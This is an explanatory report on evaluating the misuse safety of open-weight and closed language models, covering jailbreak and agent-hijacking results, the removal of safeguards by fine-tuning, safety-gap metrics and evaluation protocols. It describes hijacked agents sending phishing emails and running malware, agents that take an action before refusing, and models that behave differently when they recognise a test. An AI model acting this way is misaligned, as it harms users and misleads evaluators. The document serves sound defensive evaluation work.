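For an open-weight model, evaluators should score the chain of thought as well as the answer, because users can read both. The usual StrongREJECT set-up would miss harmful instructions in the chain of thought that come before a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for example, gave the judge only the prompt and the final answer.

The chain of thought and the final answer should be scored separately, by the same standard of usefulness. A chain of thought that contains only a mention of the danger and reasons not to help gives no usable help, however alarming its vocabulary. Evaluators can then report how often the answer is harmful and how often at least one of the two is. The first rate is appropriate for a service that hides the chain of thought, and the second for downloaded weights.

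Chains of thought are somewhat harder for judges to assess than prompts or answers. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 models built to detect unsafe content, and most did best on prompts and worst on chains of thought. But the drop from answers to chains of thought can be small. For YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the F1 score (which penalises both missed harm and false alarms) fell from 86.11% to 84.26%.

A single score for the chain of thought shows whether it contains harmful help, but not how the model came to give it. Kakkar and colleagues recommend labelling each sentence to trace this process, because some models override their safety concerns gradually while others switch abruptly to planning the harmful task. A developer may need different remedies for gradual and abrupt changes.

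## How should open-weight and closed models be compared, and what have comparisons found?

Evaluators comparing an open-weight model with a closed one must first decide whether to compare the trained models, the finished services, or the help a determined person could get from each. The best closed services resist misuse much better than open models running without filters. But some closed models also do badly. On one public set of harmful requests in late 2025, xAI's Grok-4 did worse than DeepSeek-R1.

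### A model alone, or a model with filters

A closed service combines a model with its provider's filters, while downloaded weights come without them. If the closed service refuses more often, a tester can't tell whether its developer trained a safer model or just runs better filters. Filters can have a large effect, as DeepSeek found when it tested R1 on HarmBench with and without them.

Three comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions:

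| Comparison | What it can show | How to run the closed model | How to run the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model against model | Whose training produced better refusals or more dangerous skill | With its filters off | From the weights, with no filters |
| Product against product | Which service is safer to offer to customers or staff | Through its provider's service | Through a service with its usual filters |
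| What a motivated user can obtain | Who could get harmful help, and from where | Through its provider's service | From the weights, with no filters |

Outsiders usually can't compare model against model, because only the provider can switch off a closed model's filters. Government institutes can sometimes arrange it.

Comparing products suits a company choosing a chatbot for its website, since the company will use the filters along with the model. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that testers should prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles. That makes sense here, because a bank and a games company need different things from a chatbot.

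FAR.AI compared four closed products under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These products differ so much that an average for "closed models" would not describe any of them well.

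The third comparison deliberately treats the two kinds of model differently, because a person seeking harmful help would also face filters on a closed model but not on an open-weight one. Such a person can also try several models. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole ecosystem therefore depends greatly on its weakest capable models. Evaluators who want to know what a motivated user can obtain should thus look at the worst result as well as the average.

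### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek and American models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

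CAISI also tested how well agents resist malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The R1-0528 agents were much less secure, but the ratio doesn't show how often they failed. Failure rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

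The 94% figure shows that a jailbreak easily got past R1-0528's refusals, but CAISI's key findings don't include a rate for the same requests without a jailbreak. On Nous Research's RefusalBench, which uses direct requests, R1-0528 refused about as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The two tests used different prompts, but together they suggest that R1-0528 did refuse some direct requests, though its refusals were shallow.

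The comparison may reflect providers' filters as well as training, depending on how CAISI ran the models. It ran a later DeepSeek model from the weights, on cloud hardware. If it did the same in 2025, DeepSeek's filters played no part, while any filters at OpenAI and Anthropic would have improved the closed American models' results. The comparison would then be a better guide to what a motivated user could obtain than to whose training was better. Separate results for gpt-oss, which has no provider's filter when run from the weights, would help distinguish the effects of training from those of filters, but the key findings give a single figure for the American models.

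CAISI's announcement was openly political. It quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That tone is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues had already found a wide gap between R1 and o3-mini on cyberattack requests made without a jailbreak.

### What CAISI tested later

CAISI has since published evaluations of three more Chinese open-weight models. None repeats the jailbreak or hijacking tests, so these evaluations can't show whether Chinese models have improved on those measures.

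| Model | Published | What CAISI measured | Evidence on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, censorship and adoption | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, censorship and adoption | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability and cost | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capability | Whether its safeguards stopped offensive cyber work |

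CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. It warned against comparing these scores with those in its DeepSeek report because it had since added questions. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5%. A model with modest hacking skill could still readily help with an attack, and CAISI published nothing on whether K2 Thinking would.

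CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is useful mainly for its method. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included two non-public ones. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers who choose their own safety tests could similarly make their models look safer than they are.

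CAISI combined results from different benchmarks with a formula from educational testing. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Because the formula estimates difficulty separately, models that attempted different but overlapping sets of tasks can share one scale. On that scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

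Evaluators could adapt this formula to harmful requests, with θ as a model's tendency to help and δ as how hard it is to get help with a particular prompt. A model that answered only the mildest harmful requests would then score differently from one that answered the same number of far worse ones.

### Kimi K3 and disabled safeguards

For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI disabled the system-level safeguards on the closed American models. This reduced refusals, so the tests could measure the most each model could do. The public versions of those models have the safeguards switched on.

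The agencies published the assessment before Moonshot released K3's weights, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were available. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them.

K3 was clearly less capable than the best closed models. In 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven.

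One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the observed rate is a very imprecise estimate. K3's overall cyber score is also less certain than the other models' scores because it comes from a single benchmark.

The assessment shows that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It can't show whether a member of the public would get more help from K3 or from a stronger closed model, because the agencies had removed the closed models' filters. If a closed model completes the attack in 70% of unblocked attempts, but its provider blocks 98% of attempts, an attacker would succeed in 1.4% of attempts (0.70 × 0.02). With a much weaker open model that is never blocked, the attacker would succeed in 10%. The 98% is invented, and finding the real figure would require testing the closed models again with their safeguards on.

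### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The broadest comparison to date is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. It covers 56 models, and its stated aim is to simulate a motivated user. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally, without safety classifiers (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

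The index combines five tests, four of them adapted from public ones (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The company wrote the fifth, which tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. For FORTRESS, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the response. A judge model that has to check specific points is less likely to be swayed by a confident tone than one that grades on general impression.

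To measure over-refusal, Artificial Analysis also uses harmless requests about the same types of harm. For example, it might pair a request to write malware with a question about how to remove it. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the subject rather than the user's aim.

The composite score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. As an ordinary weighted average, it would be

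*S* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*C*

where *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests, *C* is the compliance rate on harmless ones, and *w* is a weight above 0.5. Suppose model A refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and answers 98%. With an illustrative weight of 0.75, A scores 0.75 × 96 + 0.25 × 80 = 92.0, and B scores 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 98 = 90.5. With a weight of 0.6, A scores 89.6 and B scores 92.0.

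The two models swap places in the ranking at a weight of about 0.69. Which one is better depends on how bad it is to help one more criminal compared with turning away one more honest user, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A model that refuses everything would still score 75 with the first weight, so a decent score isn't necessarily evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from honest ones.

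Applied Scientific avoids that last problem in its leaderboard by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones. Models that refuse everything and models that refuse nothing both score 0. Model A would score 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 and model B 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86. But this formula weights the two kinds of error equally, which is hard to defend for requests about nerve agents. With any of these formulas, readers also need to see both rates.

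Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by a model from refusals by the service around it. This helps show how much of a closed product's score comes from filters, but it can't fully show how the model would behave without them. Suppose a filter blocks 30 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 65 of the other 70. The service refuses 95%. Without the filter, the model might have refused all 30 blocked requests or none, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

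The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That avoids arguments about what a model should refuse, but open models from 2026 already refuse most blatant requests and do much worse when the user's purpose is unclear. The index also does not yet cover malicious tool use by agents.

Artificial Analysis chose these harms with advice from industry partners. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop a taxonomy of risks to go with the index, with support from companies including Nous Research and Reflection. Several of these companies release models that such an index could rank. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but it is a good reason to check them against tests that the industry did not help design.

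*DualChem*, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, covers some of the ambiguous requests that the index leaves out. It tests whether a model will give an answer that could support either legitimate research or harmful activity (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale AI developed it with advice from CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

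### What other comparisons have found

Well-known tests of direct requests no longer distinguish the best models. The cloud company Ubicloud compared three open models with Claude on several public safety benchmarks and found that Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude. Three of the four models refused 96 to 99% of HarmBench's prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed with an average score of 78.9, compared with 93.6 for Nemotron. Ubicloud warns that a buyer who looked only at these results would conclude that the leading open models are about as safe as Claude.

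Older results show more variation. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces scores from five tests, on which 1 is the best possible score:

| Model | Weights | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
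| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The two open models rank in the middle of the table, and Llama 4 Maverick is level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 has a nearly perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests but fails more than half of HarmBench. All six models did well on the other four tests, so their averages are much closer together than their HarmBench scores.

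Some models also do much worse when the prompt includes images. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 responded safely 97.24% of the time in adversarial tests with images. On one of those tests, the safe response rates of the open Qwen3-VL and the closed Gemini 3 Pro both fell to about 60%.

Gray Swan measures how often jailbreaks get models to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker ranks 54 models by the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For three closed models from November 2026, the rates were:

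| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since an approach that has just failed will often fail again. But Faisal reports that the safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

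Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the latest, held in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The Nemotron model also did badly on indirect prompt injection, for which Faisal reports an attack success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

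### Open models as agents

The evaluation company Arena launched a safety ranking for agents on 3 December 2026. It covers only open-weight models, so it can't be used to compare them with closed ones, but its requests are more realistic than those in most of the tests above. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model should refuse, and found 735 about cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each of 15 models then attempted every request five times in an offline environment, and other models graded how much help it gave.

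The models in Arena's test complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did best at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did worst at 44.2%. Kimi K3.1 Pro had complied with only 0.3% of direct requests in FAR.AI's test, which covered weapons and cyberattacks but not fraud or privacy. In Arena's test, the models complied more often with requests about fraud (18.9%) than about cyberattacks (11.6%), so the choice of topics probably explains part of the difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro's two results.

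An agent's first move was a good predictor of whether it would comply. Agents that started by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that replied in words first. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took an action before refusing. A grader who read only the final message would count those as ordinary refusals.

Arena's repeated runs also show how much a single attempt can miss. On average, the models complied at least once in five attempts with 28.8% of requests. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied with 44.2% of requests per run, and with 68.3% at least once in five runs. If its attempts had been independent, the five-run figure would have been about 95% (1 − 0.558⁵). The model must therefore have refused some requests nearly every time and helped with others nearly every time. Five attempts at one request thus give much less information than one attempt at each of five requests.

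### Size, release date and country

Open and closed models differ in more than access to their weights, and each difference can distort a comparison.

Small models are often worse at both recognising harm and carrying out harmful tasks, so comparisons should account for size. The smaller the K2-Horizon model, the less reliably it refused. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so evaluators can't match them by number of parameters. They can match them by general ability instead, as Artificial Analysis does by plotting its Safety Index against its intelligence index. Matching by ability is useful for comparing training. Someone worried about misuse should also compare the strongest open-weight model with the strongest closed one, since a capable attacker would choose the strongest model available.

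Release dates matter because safety training has improved quickly. CAISI's 2025 comparison included the original R1 from January and GPT-5 from August. Newer models are not always safer, though, since R1-0528 was more secure than V3.1, which DeepSeek released later, in August. A comparison should use models released within a few months of each other, or report both the gap between models released at the same time and the gap between the best models available today.

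Country of origin is the hardest difference to remove when comparing open and closed models. CAISI compared Chinese open models with mostly closed American ones, so its results can't separate the effect of openness from that of Chinese developers' priorities. American open models help separate the two. Inkling 2 Small complied only 3.6% of the time in Arena's test, so a model can have open weights without being highly compliant. American models aren't always secure, since Nemotron did poorly in Gray Swan's tests. Chinese developers differ just as much, with Kimi K3.1 Pro complying about a fifth as often as MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

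The cleanest comparison would use an open and a closed model from the same developer, released together, with the closed model's filters off. OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5, released within days of each other in August 2025, come close to this, although GPT-5 is much more capable. A difference between them would still not show that openness itself affected safety. A developer that plans to publish weights may train the model differently, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, because it knows it can't add filters later.

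### A protocol for comparing models

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) finds common problems at each of three stages of safety evaluation. A comparison of models can therefore be hard to interpret, even with carefully chosen prompts, if the tests are run or graded carelessly.

1. State which of the three comparisons the test makes. Record whether each model ran from its weights or through a service, and which filters were on. Where possible, run open models both with and without a typical filter.

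2. Give every model the same prompts, with a matching harmless request for each harmful one. Include requests whose purpose is unclear as well as blatant ones.

3. Send the direct requests first, then add jailbreaks. Two models might both comply with 94 of 100 requests under a jailbreak, although one had complied with 40 when simply asked and the other with 4. The jailbreak results alone would hide this difference.

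4. Fix the system prompt and the amount of reasoning. The safety of gpt-oss-120b varied enormously with its reasoning setting in the tests by Fu and colleagues. CAISI ran V4 Pro with its developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out configuration errors. Safety evaluators could likewise reproduce a published refusal rate before trusting their own copy of a model. They should also test the lowest reasoning setting, since anyone running an open model can choose it.

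5. Translate the prompts into several languages, and score political questions separately. Kimi K2 Thinking's results in Chinese and English show how misleading one language can be.

6. Include agent tasks, and grade the actions as well as the final message. Tests should cover both harmful requests from the user and malicious instructions that the agent comes across while working.

7. Keep some prompts private. Gray Swan does this so that its prompts don't end up in training data. The drawback is that outsiders can't check private prompts for mistakes, so evaluators should also publish results on a public set. A model that does much better on the public set may have trained on it.

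8. Repeat each prompt, but spend most of the budget on more prompts. To distinguish reliably between compliance rates of 2% and 4%, evaluators need about 1,100 separate prompts for each model. Repeated answers to a few prompts can't replace them, because a model tends to treat the same request in the same way each time.

9. Use the same judge model for every model, have people check a sample from each, and publish the two error rates separately.

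The full protocol is expensive, especially when it covers agents and several languages. Evaluators on small budgets should prioritize direct requests, harmless counterparts to those requests, and a clear record of the filters, because without these even a large difference between two models is hard to interpret.

### Models that notice they are being tested

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Test prompts can be easy to spot because they often describe an extreme crime in one sentence with no background, and simulated networks may contain invented company names or suspiciously convenient weaknesses. If a model refuses because a prompt looks like a safety test, its measured compliance rate will be too low. The rate can also be too high, because an agent that decides its environment is simulated may carry out an attack it would otherwise refuse.

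With a reasoning model, evaluators can search the chain of thought for remarks that the situation looks artificial, then compare compliance rates in responses with and without them. Suppose a model makes such remarks in 200 of 1,000 responses, and complies in 2% of those and 12% of the rest. Its overall compliance rate is 10%, but 12% may be closer to its rate with real users. The 12% figure may also be too high, because the prompts that look most artificial may be the most blatantly harmful ones, which the model would have refused anyway.

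A better check is to write two versions of each prompt that ask for the same help, one with the usual signs of a test and one with realistic background. If compliance differs between the versions, the signs of a test probably affect it. Evaluators should do the same with the harmless requests, since extra background can make any request look more legitimate. Arena's method of starting from real conversations removes some of the signs, although an agent might still notice that it has no internet connection.

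These checks work better on open models than on closed ones. Anyone running an open model can read its whole chain of thought and examine its internal activity, while the provider of a closed model may show only a summary or nothing. Evaluators may therefore find more signs of test awareness in open models simply because they can see more. When a closed model's reasoning is hidden, they should record its awareness as unknown, not zero. Even a full chain of thought can't rule out awareness, because a model may respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them.

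## What should be tested when an open model's safeguards can be removed?

Evaluators should test an open-weight model both as its developer released it and with its safeguards removed. Testing the released version shows how the model will behave for ordinary users and in most products, while testing it without safeguards shows how much it could help someone determined to misuse it.

### Do default refusals matter?

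One objection to refusal tests is that they are uninformative for open models, because a determined user can remove the refusals. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI likewise warns that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust those are. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises other developers for judging possible harm by how often the released model refuses unsafe prompts, since attackers may not use that version.

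The objection is right about skilled attackers and anyone willing to look for a copy that a skilled person has modified. But many people use open models with little or no modification. The download page for *GLM-5.3* listed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed copies and only three fine-tuned versions. This is only weak evidence about how people use the model, because one person can download it many times and private modifications don't appear on the page.

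The default behaviour also affects people who never chose the model, such as the customers of a shop that builds its chatbot on unmodified weights. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

Casper and colleagues note that compression and harmless fine-tuning can both accidentally impair a model's safety. Evaluators should therefore test the original model, popular compressed copies of it, and the model after ordinary fine-tuning.

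The table shows which tests bear on each source of harm.

| Source of harm | Do the released model's refusals help? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who asks on impulse | Yes | The released model |
| A product that runs the model unmodified | Yes | The released model, in conversation and as an agent |
| A company that fine-tunes the model for ordinary work | Only if they survive | The model after harmless fine-tuning |
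| Someone who downloads a modified copy | No | The model without safeguards |
| A skilled, well-funded group | No | The model without safeguards, after extra training in the dangerous subject |

The objection that safeguards can be removed matters most for rare, catastrophic attacks, because a few determined people could do most of the damage. Default refusals matter more for common harms such as petty fraud, where many casual users can each do a little damage.

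### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a way to put both tests on one scale. They would ideally ask a model dangerous questions and have experts check the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore estimate a model's usable dangerous capability from two separate measurements:

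*D* = *A* × *C*

Here *A* is the model's accuracy on proxy questions, and *C* is the share of harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is the model's *D* without safeguards minus its *D* as released.

The proxy questions come from a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They are harmless in themselves but draw on knowledge that an attacker would also need. The toolkit records whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would otherwise have refused, so refusals hardly affect accuracy.

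The compliance test uses 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. R1-70b wrote the requests, a safety classifier discarded those it considered safe, and a StrongREJECT judge scores the tested model's replies. The classifier let through some doubtful cases, including a published example that asks for an antidote to a poison rather than help with a weapon.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion, with and without their safeguards. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, though Llama 3.3 70B complied much more often. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and barely changed accuracy,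 because the safeguards had kept the models from sharing their knowledge but hadn't erased it.

The gap grew with model size in both families. Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 as released, so testing only the released versions would have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest. Without safeguards, the larger models scored much higher because they knew more. None of the ten is a reasoning model, and two families are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

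### A worked example

Suppose testers run these tests on four models. As released, three refuse nearly all harmful requests, and the fourth never learned to refuse. One of the three has safeguards so durable that the testers fail to remove them.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance as released | Score as released | Compliance after attempted removal | Score after attempted removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
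| Capable, refuses | 0.70 | 5% | 0.035 | 95% | 0.665 | 0.630 |
| Capable, never refused | 0.70 | 93% | 0.651 | 95% | 0.665 | 0.014 |
| Ignorant, refuses | 0.25 | 5% | 0.013 | 95% | 0.238 | 0.225 |
| Capable, durable refusals | 0.70 | 5% | 0.035 | 5% | 0.035 | 0 |

The model that never refused has almost no safety gap, yet it is as dangerous as the first model is once its safeguards are removed. The model with durable refusals also has no gap, because its refusals survive attempts to remove them. A developer who published only the gap could therefore make a non-refusing model look like the safest kind of open model. Evaluators should report accuracy and compliance separately, before and after removal.

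The ignorant model scores 0.238 because a model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Evaluators can correct for this by replacing *A* with (*A* − 0.25) / 0.75, which gives the ignorant model a score of 0 and reduces the first model's score without safeguards from 0.665 to 0.57.

The correction also widens the measured gap in knowledge between the smallest and largest Llama models. The smallest model's accuracy falls from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%, so the largest now scores twice as high.

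Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than planning an experiment or working out why it failed. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless proxies, which would make the score too high. Multiplying two averages is accurate only if a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it can answer correctly. If it complies mostly with requests it can't answer well, the product overstates the danger.

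Multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that removing safeguards does to a model. In some modified Llama models, multiple-choice accuracy held up but the quality of answers to open-ended trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, while other models lost almost nothing. Evaluators should check that a modified model still works properly before concluding that it is harmless.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

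A misuser with enough skill can remove a model's refusals and also train it further in a dangerous subject. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how far such a person could get. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a large budget who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers made three kinds of modified model from a nearly finished copy of the model. The first refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts, with no loss of general ability. The second also had extra training in biology and in using a web browser. The third had extra training on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

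The researchers compared these models with OpenAI's closed o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

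The biology results show how misleading a test of the released model can be. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored above the baseline for human experts. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest.

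The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, but usually not by much. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing.

The released model had never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training produced at most a slight improvement on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error. No model completed any task in simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

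Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models, but wouldn't advance them much. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. In the comparison, only gpt-oss had extra training, and the other open models could probably have scored higher with it. The finding of a small marginal risk is more convincing because the comparison probably overstated that risk.

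The worst-case estimate is less reliable. The researchers had limited training data and used simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI also had an interest in finding its model safe to release, although SecureBio's involvement somewhat reduces this concern.

The cybersecurity results are out of date, since the best open models of 2026 can complete some simulated network attacks. The design remains useful because it measures separately what the released model will do, what it can do once it stops refusing, and what further training can add. For gpt-oss, much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training it to use a browser, but neither made much difference in cybersecurity.

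Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, though their survey mainly discusses models from 2025 and earlier. They worry that without common tests of modified models, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations.

### How durable are safeguards?

Two models with the same refusal rate can differ in how hard their refusals are to remove. Researchers have tried many ways of training models to resist modification, with disappointing results. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand extensive retraining, but independent testers then defeat them with far less. Defences that hold up tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

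Enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only try to make removal too burdensome for most people. Evaluators should therefore measure how much compliance rises as attackers put in more effort. They should also test several kinds of modification, because a safeguard that survives one may fail against another. Independent testers should do this work, because developers' own results have often been too optimistic.

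### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data. Refusal training lowers *C* in the formula above, while filtering is meant to lower *A*, so some of the benefit of filtering should remain after someone removes the refusals. If filtering cut the first hypothetical model's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.40, its corrected score without safeguards would fall from 0.57 to 0.19, but a refusal test would show no change.

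The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues describe 2025 work by Kyle O'Brien and others in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Across the studies Casper and colleagues review, filtering out a whole scientific field seems to protect a model more durably than filtering out toxic language or a narrow topic.

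OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, with refusals removed, to a version of o4-mini that also had refusals removed. o4-mini is an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

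This doesn't contradict O'Brien's result. Halving some biology data is a much weaker measure than removing a field, and a model may learn most of what it needs from the half that remains. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways. But the comparison shows that evaluators have to measure a model's knowledge rather than assume that the developer's data filtering kept it out.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous knowledge that a document supplies, so evaluators should test filtered models with search tools as well as from memory. A model that understands the subject may be better at finding and using such documents, as human experts are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering may also work poorly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

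### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3, a capable model, but still left important questions untested. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks to assess its security and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

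In its model card, Z.ai attributes the concern to cyber skills that developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so at least some of that skill was intended. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%.

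Baptista and Chen list the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement may influence a large cloud company, but it doesn't apply to an individual who misuses the model.

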